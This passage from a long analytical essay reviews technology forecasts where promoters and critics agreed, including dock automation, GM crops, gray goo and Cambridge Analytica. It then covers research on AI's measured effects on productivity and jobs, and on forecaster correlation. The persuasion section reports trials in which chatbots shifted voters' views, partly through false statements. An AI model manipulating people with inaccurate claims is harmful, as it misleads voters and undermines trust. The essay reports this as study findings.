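They were less clearly right about the total number of jobs. According to Labor Arts, the need for labor on the West Coast waterfront stayed fairly stable because mechanization came with much more cargo. Air Freight News (2023) credits the agreement with helping Pacific ports capture the growing container trade, and contrasts them with East and Gulf Coast ports, where union members resisted. But much of that growth was trade with Asia, which would have favored Pacific ports whatever their unions did.

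International Socialist Review condemned the bargain as an invitation to the worst kind of speedup. It gave the ratification vote as 7,862 to 3,695, so nearly a third of those voting were against. The job guarantee covered only the existing workforce and did nothing for a young man who might have become a docker ten years later, if fewer men were then needed for each ship.

Bridges's union had different evidence from the Triple Revolution committee and made different demands. Dockworkers could watch a crane unload a ship, so they did not have to rely on an employer's forecast. They also bargained for guarantees that would pay out if the work disappeared but would cost employers little otherwise. If the union had overestimated the danger, it would have given up its work rules for too little, but its members would still have had their pensions.

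### Genetically modified crops

Companies and campaigners disagreed for years about most aspects of genetically modified crops, but both habitually exaggerated. In *Both Sides Now*, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone (2002) wrote about the fallacies of what he called the genetic-modification wars.

*A Science of the Gray* (Stone 2005) describes how British supermarkets began taking genetically modified food off their shelves in 1998, after which biotechnology companies looked for a more appealing argument. Feeding poor countries became their main one, and in 2000 Monsanto and six other firms founded a public relations group with $250 million to promote it. In 1999, however, more than 99 percent of the land planted with modified crops was in the United States, Canada and Argentina.

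The group's best advertisement was Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to supply vitamin A to poor children. Time magazine put it on the cover in July 2000 as a plant that "could save a million kids a year." The companies had refused to pay for developing it, but apparently spent more on advertising it than the Rockefeller Foundation had spent creating it. In 2013 the institute in charge of testing the rice acknowledged that nobody had determined whether eating it every day improved vitamin A levels in people who were deficient.

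Opponents of genetically modified crops were as sure of themselves as promoters were. Stone (2015), in *Biotechnology, Schismogenesis, and the Demise of Uncertainty*, collects opponents' claims that modified corn was highly toxic and that modified cotton had driven thousands of Indian farmers to suicide. He also collects promoters' claims that the world would starve without modified crops and that the crops were free of risk. Each side had accused the other of crimes against humanity. Stone calls this "schismogenesis", the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's word for a quarrel in which each side takes a more extreme position in reaction to the other.

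He also explains how each side found support for its claims. Campaigners in rich countries publicized reports from villages in poor ones, and the villagers' groups gained credibility from the foreign attention. Companies gave researchers data, money and publicity, and the researchers took shortcuts to reach the firm conclusions that journals prefer. Other researchers who took the same shortcuts then reviewed their papers. Both sides came independently to believe that the seeds themselves would determine what happened to the farmers who planted them.

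The results of planting modified cotton in India depended on many other factors, including irrigation. According to The New Atlantis, a 2015 paper found that modified cotton was likely to pay off on irrigated land, but most Indian cotton depends on rain. If the rain fails, a farmer who bought the more expensive seed loses more money. People who wanted to know whether modified cotton was good or bad for India had little interest in an answer that depended on irrigation.

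The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) reviewed two decades of evidence. It found no substantiated evidence that modified foods on the market were riskier to health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It found little more support for promoters' claims than for critics'. According to The Nature Institute's summary of the review, yields of American corn, soybeans and cotton had kept rising, but there was no significant evidence that genetic engineering had made them rise faster.

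Many critics had never argued about toxicity or yields. *Breeding Sanity into the GM Food Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an exchange over sending modified grain to Africa as food aid. The opponents talked about what would happen to farming once people planted the grain. The crop scientist Norman Borlaug accused them of making false statements about food safety, though they had made none. Stone describes a similar tradition of argument, which mainly objects that farmers come to depend on companies for seed. Someone can make that objection however well the seed performs, so the 2016 findings on health and yields do not affect it.

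### Nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler raised both hopes and fears about nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to cure diseases and make goods very cheaply. He also warned that self-copying machines that escaped control might consume the living world, a possibility that became known as "gray goo."

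Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in Wired magazine in April 2000. He had read Drexler and believed him, and he proposed that scientists give up research into self-replicating technologies. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organization, also wrote about runaway replicators. But when it called for a moratorium in 2002 and 2003, it mainly argued that companies were already putting tiny manufactured particles into products such as sunscreen, though hardly anyone had studied whether they were toxic.

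Chemists eventually turned against the premise. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that no mechanical finger could pick up and place individual atoms the way Drexler needed. The two debated in print in 2003, and Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children. Smalley had his own reasons to dislike the story, since his field was asking Congress for billions of dollars. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators. No one has built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described.

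That year Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering also dismissed gray goo as a concern for the foreseeable future. But they took the particles seriously and recommended that regulators treat them as new substances, even when the same chemical was already sold in larger pieces. They gave more weight to the ETC Group's modest worry than to Joy's dramatic one. Still, perhaps few people would have commissioned a study of sunscreen if newspapers had not been printing stories about gray goo. Nordmann's complaint about ethicists who skip the "if" dates from the years just after this dispute.

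### Cambridge Analytica and measured persuasion

In 2016 Alexander Nix, the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, told audiences that his firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and choose political messages to match. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee, revealed that the firm had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people without their consent. He described the result as a tool of psychological warfare. Newspapers and politicians appalled by the company often repeated Nix's account of what it could do.

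The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, seized the firm's computers and investigated for more than two years. In October 2020 the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote to Parliament that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. Some of the firm's staff had doubted that its predictions were accurate. She found no significant evidence that it had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries. Her investigation could not measure whether any voter had changed their mind, but it undermined most of Nix's sales pitch.

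Denham's office fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the legal maximum at the time, for failing to protect users' information. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion over privacy. Regulators had to show that Facebook had mishandled data, whether or not the personality scores worked. Still, critics who focused on mind control helped make the scandal famous, and the fines might have been smaller without them.

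Tests of today's chatbots give a different picture of their power to persuade. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

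*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports a much larger set of trials, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring a conversation to the individual changed its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point. Training a model specifically to persuade made a much larger difference, and so did telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

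In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies found for television-style advertisements. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

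The claim that software can change political opinions is better supported now than it was in 2018, but the persuasion doesn't work the way Nix advertised. The models in these trials persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false, and knowing their personalities helped little. The participants had also agreed to talk with a chatbot, usually for pay. A campaign would have to get undecided voters to do this without pay, so a 4-point shift in a trial is a poor guide to how many votes would change. Newer models may be more persuasive than the ones in these studies.

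### The Internet's electricity

In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming," by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. Mills had estimated that the Internet already used about 8 percent of American electricity, and the two men forecast that computers and the Internet would use half of the country's electricity within about a decade. Mills's estimate appeared in a report for the Greening Earth Society, a group that the coal industry had founded, and the report's message was that the country would need more coal.

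That same year, Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues checked the estimate item by item and found it was about eight times too high. Among other things, Mills had assumed that ordinary computers drew far more power than measurements showed. In a fuller study in 2001, the laboratory's researchers estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2 percent of American electricity. By 2006, when most of the forecast's ten years had passed, data centers used about 1.5 percent.

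The figure kept circulating because people with opposite aims could use it. Coal producers could cite it as a reason to build power plants, and people who disliked the Internet's growth could cite it as evidence of waste. Two decades later, environmentalists were the ones who exaggerated. In 2019 the Shift Project, a French think tank that campaigns on climate, published a widely repeated estimate of the emissions from watching online video. George Kamiya of the International Energy Agency showed that it was far too high, partly because someone had confused bits with bytes, which differ by a factor of eight.

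Koomey and his colleagues also found that computing in data centers rose by about 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only 6 percent because the equipment became much more efficient. A forecast that assumed electricity use would grow as fast as computing would have been far too high.

This history does not justify dismissing today's forecasts, because efficiency gains no longer keep up with AI's demand for electricity. In 2024 the Berkeley laboratory, which had corrected the 1999 figure, estimated that data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Sanders and the companies can now both cite measurements when they say that AI needs a great deal of power.

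### What six cases can show

These six cases are not a random sample. A list of famous agreements will contain too many false ones, because people remember a technology as "hyped" when a prediction about it fails. When promoters and opponents agree and turn out to be right, the controversy ends and there is no embarrassing headline to quote. Telephone companies replaced most of their switchboard operators with automatic equipment, as Tilly notes from his own experience of running a switchboard in the 1980s, but hardly anyone cites this as an example of hype.

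A single document can make some claims that fail and others that hold up better. The Triple Revolution memorandum is remembered for its mistake about jobs. It also said that nuclear weapons could obliterate civilization but could not win wars. Many of the weapons' builders would have accepted that claim, and nobody calls it criti-hype. Joy's essay is famous for warning about replicators, which never came. But he was at least as worried about intelligent machines, and he expected computers to match the processing power of the human brain by about 2030. That part of the essay seems much more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2010.

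The cases are also hard to count, because a forecast can be right about what a technology does and wrong about its effect on jobs. Containers cut the labor needed for each ship, as both sides had expected, yet work on the West Coast docks seems to have stayed fairly stable. Automation raised output per worker, but factories kept hiring. Both forecasts would count as right if judged on capability, but judging them on job losses would make the automation forecast wrong and the container forecast hard to classify. The list also leaves out technologies that governments banned or slowed, which matter most for the inevitability claim.

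Harry Bridges is a counterexample to the claim that opponents are always fooled when they agree with promoters, and the gray goo case shows that agreement between enemies is not a reliable sign of truth. But six cases cannot show how often such agreement is right. Estimating that would require a list of technologies compiled before their outcomes were known. One possible source is the archive of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the early 1970s until 1995 and published some 750 reports on a wide range of subjects, including many no longer remembered as controversial.

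## Measured effects on productivity and employment

AI companies and people who fear losing their jobs to AI both expect it to make work much faster. The companies sell their products on that promise, and the workers think employers will need fewer people as a result. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this expectation on programmers, who had adopted AI sooner than most workers.

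### Programmers who slowed down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

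Because the METR programmers described each job before the coin toss, they could not appear more productive by splitting one job into three or by writing longer code. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submissions, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done. The METR programmers wrote 47 percent more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, so a researcher who counted lines would have reported a large gain.

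In a trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on 246 tasks by 24 percent, but it increased that time by 19 percent. After the trial, they still thought AI had saved them 20 percent. Becker and colleagues had also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent and the machine learning experts 38 percent.

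The programmers forecast fairly well which jobs would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the results. But they were wrong about AI, as was everyone else the researchers asked. A union leaflet warning programmers about layoffs would have been based on the same mistake.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best, where the model lacked knowledge they had gained over years and never written down. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the projects' size and the models' unreliability.

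The sample of sixteen people was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The researchers warned against applying the result to beginners, small new projects or later models. Speed-ups in earlier trials came from easier conditions. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), for example, programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub's Copilot assistant. Becker and colleagues put the speed-up at 56 percent and pointed out that the models had probably seen many such servers in their training data.

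### The same trial with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, many were using agents such as Claude Code, which can work through a job on their own. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. For the returning group, the plausible range ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

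METR called its own data unreliable because AI had become too popular to test in this way. Some programmers refused to join if they had to do half of their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and could not say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

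Most of these problems would make AI look less useful than it is, and METR concluded that programmers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026, though it could not say how much faster. Programmers' refusal to work without AI is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems, since the first group liked a tool that was slowing them down. But the models have improved a great deal since then, and people have become better at using them.

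Skeptics of AI quickly adopted the 19 percent figure, and people still quote it although the tools it described have been superseded. A post by the technology commentator Dubach (2026) listed it first among its key takeaways a week after METR published its newer results. Quoting it as a fact about today's AI is the same mistake as quoting the 47 percent figure for jobs as a forecast, because both leave out the conditions attached to the number.

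### Customer support and office work

The best evidence from outside programming shows gains, though smaller than the economists expected for programmers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Beginners gained the most. The most experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

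If agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour and customers do not ask for more help, an employer could manage with 13 percent fewer agents. The number of customer service representatives in the United States has been shrinking, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that it will keep falling.

The decline in customer service jobs supports the claim that AI is already eliminating jobs but does not prove it on its own, because companies had been steering customers toward websites and apps for years.

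*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues at Microsoft and a Harvard economist, reports one of the largest trials of AI in ordinary offices. They gave randomly chosen people at 66 companies an assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. After a few months, those who used it were spending two fewer hours a week on email. They found no change in how much other work people did or what kind of work it was. Someone who saves two hours on email may leave on time or write a more careful report, and neither would appear in the company's accounts.

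### Denmark's pay records

To find out whether saved time leads to higher pay or fewer jobs, researchers need to know who uses AI and what then happens to those workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines both kinds of data for Denmark, matching a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to the government's monthly records of earnings and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations where AI should matter early, including accountants, programmers, journalists, office clerks and teachers.

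Among Danes in these jobs, about 40 percent had tried a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to encourage it. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, paid for them and offered training, 93 percent had tried one, 28 percent used one every day, and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT came out. The average effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. They found the same for daily users and for people who reported large time savings.

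About 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking what the chatbot had written or drawing up rules for its use. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But too few people switched to raise average earnings.

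The Danish records stop in December 2024, before most workers could use agents, so they provide strong evidence about chatbots but little about what came later. Comparing workers with and without chatbots also misses effects on both groups, which could occur if AI lets one firm take customers from another or if firms stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon.

### Young workers in the United States

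The most cited evidence of harm concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

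Older workers in the same occupations showed no such gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they see no widespread job loss from AI. Firms are hiring fewer young people rather than firing more of them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where, according to data Anthropic publishes, people mostly ask Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it for help, young workers did about as well as before.

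Earlier versions of the study, from 2025, put the gap at 13 and then 16 percent. The rise to 19 percent exaggerates the change because the researchers also switched to a simpler measure, which gives a gap of 15 percent for July 2025.

Critics have offered several other explanations. The first was interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT arrived. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that higher rates slow hiring in general but do not explain why beginners in jobs exposed to AI fared worst. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, and so does leaving out technology firms.

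Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because exposed jobs usually require a degree and anything that hurts graduates would look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it fell to 6 points, which could be chance. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because AI is best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. The data fit both their explanation and the possibility that something other than AI hurt graduates.

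The trend also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen by 30. About 13 of those 30 points only reversed the earlier rise. The rest is harder to dismiss, because the fall continued for more than three years after things had returned to normal.

The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points at ADP's clients but only 2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey. In finance, information and professional services the gaps were similar in the two sources, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differed mainly in their results for schools, hospitals and government offices. Young people may also have found work at new companies that the payroll sample leaves out.

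Studies of graduates rather than occupations give a mixed picture. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among new graduates looking for their first jobs in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The result was the same when the study included graduates who wanted a job but had not started looking. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* likewise concluded that exposure to AI did not seem to be behind the weak job market for graduates. The institute, a critic of employers with close ties to unions, thus declined to use a premise that would have suited it.

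*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs that its recent graduates had usually taken before AI spread, and then followed later graduates. In the Census Bureau's September version of the paper, employment among new graduates in the most exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points at first, and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries.

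These results conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop loses earnings but is not counted as unemployed. Household surveys also include too few recent graduates to detect small changes.

### Do the firms that use AI hire fewer people?

If AI is taking entry-level jobs, the drop in hiring should be largest at firms that use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot check this, because ADP hides the names of its clients. They found only that young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI had fallen furthest in the states where people use Claude most.

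European researchers compared firms by their use of AI and did not find larger job cuts at firms that encouraged it or used it heavily. Humlum and Vestergaard saw the same decline in young people's employment in Danish occupations exposed to AI, but firms that encouraged chatbots had not cut back more than firms that did not. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen most in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that used AI heavily was no different from that at other firms.

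A firm that becomes more productive by using AI may need more workers of every kind, even as AI takes over some of the tasks that particular workers used to do. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) separate these two effects in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, using a model that they apply to 41 countries. A firm could hire more people in total and still stop hiring junior analysts, and its overall growth would hide that change.

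Some firms may also have stopped hiring beginners because they *expect* AI to do the work, as Axios reported of some chief executives in 2025. If so, the forecast itself reduced hiring, and opponents who repeated it helped slightly to persuade employers it was true. No one has measured how much of the decline this could explain.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and other economists at several central banks and universities, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Of the firms surveyed, 69 percent were using AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Executives who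 used AI themselves did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. They predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Among about 160 million American workers, that cut would be roughly 1.1 million jobs, while the Sanders staff's forecast implies a loss of 29 million over the same period. Employees, unlike the executives, expected AI to raise employment, by 0.5 percent.

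American finance chiefs gave much higher estimates in a separate survey. The sample was 734 executives, according to the researchers' summary, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI. On average, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected a 3 percent gain in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. A few firms with very large gains could pull up the average even if most saw none. Spending is skewed in this way, since the typical firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, while the average was $8.3 million.

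The finance chiefs' figure looks high beside the national statistics. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, and by more than 2 percent in 2024. If AI had added 1.8 percent in 2025, that would exceed the growth from all causes in a normal year before the pandemic. Some of the recent pickup may well come from AI, but growth had already improved by 2024, when few companies had done more than hand out chatbots. The official figures also cannot separate AI's effect from that of new equipment, changes in the mix of businesses or people settling into new jobs after the pandemic. The METR trial is another reason for caution, since its programmers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

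### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists can also work from the bottom up, starting with the time AI saves on particular tasks. Daron Acemoglu did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), with a formula that needs only two numbers:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. If AI affects a twentieth of all work, measured by value, and makes that work a fifth cheaper, productivity rises 1 percent (1/20 × 1/5).

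Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work it would affect by the cost saving on that work. For the share, he started with ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which put about 20 percent of work within AI's reach. He then assumed that using AI would pay for itself within ten years in 23 percent of those cases, a figure from a study of computer vision. That left 4.6 percent of all work. For the saving, he averaged the early trials and got a 27 percent reduction in labor costs. Labor made up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving was 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Humlum and Vestergaard contrasted this forecast with Amodei's prediction of 10 to 20 percent unemployment to show how far apart the experts were.

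Two of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. The 23 percent came from a technology that companies had to build specially for each use, while anyone can open a chatbot. By 2025 nearly half of American workers had used AI, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Agents can also do tasks that Eloundou's raters thought would need software nobody had yet built. The table shows the formula's results with a cautious change to these inputs and a bolder one. The new inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured them across the economy.

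| | Acemoglu, 2024 | 2026, wider use | 2026, wider use and better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work within AI's reach | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of that work where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Labor saved on each task | 27% | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| **Gain in productivity** | **0.7%** | **1.4%** | **5.1%** |
| Share of all labor freed | 1.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |

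The formula gives the total gain but not how long it would take. Spread over ten years, the gain in the last column would add half a point a year to productivity growth, a noticeable but hardly revolutionary increase. Over three years, it would add about 1.7 points a year, roughly doubling the pre-pandemic rate.

Freeing 9.6 percent of labor over ten years means freeing about 1 percent a year. By the reasoning of the 1966 automation commission, the economy would have to grow 1 percent a year faster to keep everyone employed, which is demanding but not unusual. If the same share were freed over three years, the economy would have to grow 3 percent a year faster, which is far harder. So people who agree entirely about what AI can do could still disagree about whether it will cause mass unemployment, because they expect employers to adopt it at different speeds.

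By the finance chiefs' figures, output per worker in the United States would be nearly 5 percent higher after two years, already beyond the middle column. The executives in the four-country survey expect a gain of only 1.4 percent after three more years, about half of the labor saving in that column. Unless American firms are very different from the rest, one of these groups must be badly wrong.

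The formula's estimates can be too low or too high. It covers only work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and any discoveries that AI makes possible. It also works best for small changes, because as AI makes one task cheaper, the tasks it cannot do make up more of the remaining cost, and further improvements bring smaller gains.

### Why strong models can have small effects

EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports two findings from the autumn of 2026. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and employment. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about 10 people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work. The two can both be right, because Furman was describing what AI makes possible and Yale was measuring what employers had done.

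Software shows one reason for the difference. Dubach puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work of producing software. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the whole project takes only 12.5 to 17.5 percent less time. Even if writing code took no time, 65 to 75 percent of the work would remain, and reviewers would have more code to read.

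Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built a general argument on such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy over decades, as people and institutions can adapt only so fast. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the Internet as normal technologies. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organizations to adopt them. Progress in the first, which benchmarks measure, can be much faster than progress in the other two.

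Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of delayed productivity gains is electricity. The first factories to install electric motors often put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or insurers want proof that a system is safe. They note that although 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it was helping with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

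Official statistics may lag behind even these changes. A company that trains its staff and rebuilds its procedures pays for this at once and benefits later, so its productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark was at the bottom of such a curve in 2024.

In July 2025, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to transform the world quickly, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI was spreading unusually fast. They said many professionals were using chatbots before their employers or regulators had decided what to allow. They also expect future AI to do much of the adapting itself. A factory owner had to rewire the building to use electric motors, but an agent can use the email, spreadsheets and files that a company already has. If it can do a whole job, the employer does not need to redesign the job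 around it.

Evidence since then partly supports each side. In about a year, programmers went from losing time with AI to probably saving it, a much faster change than electrification. The Danes' informal use of chatbots also fits the forecasters' account. But as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, high use in Denmark did not raise pay or change hours. And agents that pass tests still need someone to check their work when an error would be serious, so how much employers save may depend on how long the checking takes.

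In a joint essay in late 2025, the two camps agreed that AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology, and that today's AI mostly is one. They disagree about whether AI that capable is coming soon. The past three years of data are therefore a poor test of either camp's view of job replacement over the next five.

### What the job data can and cannot settle

Records show that employers in the United States, Denmark and France have cut back on young workers in the jobs that AI can most easily help with or do. AI is a plausible cause of part of this cutback, and it may have contributed to the loss of customer service jobs. Campaigners have respectable evidence for the narrow claim that AI is making it harder to get a first office job, but they should add that education, remote work and the end of the pandemic boom may explain some of the cutback.

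No records support the claim that AI is already replacing a large share of workers. The records also give little support to the opposite extreme. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang of Nvidia calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense." That is too strong, given that the data show a widening gap among the young and that Nvidia sells most of the chips in question. Fairlie and Wu also note that Sam Altman had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has.

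The largest forecasts remain untested. Amodei's runs to 2030, and Suleyman's 12 to 18 months have not passed. The Danish records end before agents became common, the executives answered their survey by January 2026, and the ADP data end in June. Models have improved since all three sets of data were collected.

So far firms have adjusted by not hiring, and the rate at which people leave or lose their jobs has fallen both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that are not. Widespread replacement would eventually have to reach experienced workers, whose employment in exposed jobs has held up. If they started to leave or lose those jobs faster than other workers leave or lose theirs, that would be strong evidence of replacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their payroll figures every month, so economists would not have to wait years to see such a change.

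## Forecasts of AI capability compared with results

We may not know for years whether AI will replace most workers. Forecasts of what the models can do can be checked sooner, and many already can be. People who repeat these forecasts often cite a long list of experts who agree, so it helps to consider first how much evidence such a list provides.

### Ten forecasters and one source

Suppose ten people forecast the year in which AI will pass some test, and each is typically off by five years. If their mistakes are unrelated, some guess too early and others too late, and the average of all ten is typically off by only 1.6 years (5 ÷ √10). If they tend to make the same mistake, averaging cannot cancel it. The group is then worth this many independent forecasters:

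n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

If each of the n errors has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ² plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent forecasters has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

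If ρ is 0.6, ten forecasters are equivalent to 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones, and their average is typically off by four years. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because even a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.7. The value 0.6 is an illustration, not a measurement of AI forecasters, but they could easily reach it if they all started from the same source and each added some judgment of their own. If mistakes in the source account for 60 percent of the variance in each person's error, any two people's errors correlate at 0.6.

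The source that critics and developers share might be a company insider whose remarks circulate at parties, or a benchmark score that a company publishes with a new model. If the company trained the model on questions much like the benchmark's, everyone who reads the score will overrate the model. If the source is a careful evaluator with nothing to sell, the forecasters will probably do well, but no better than the evaluator.

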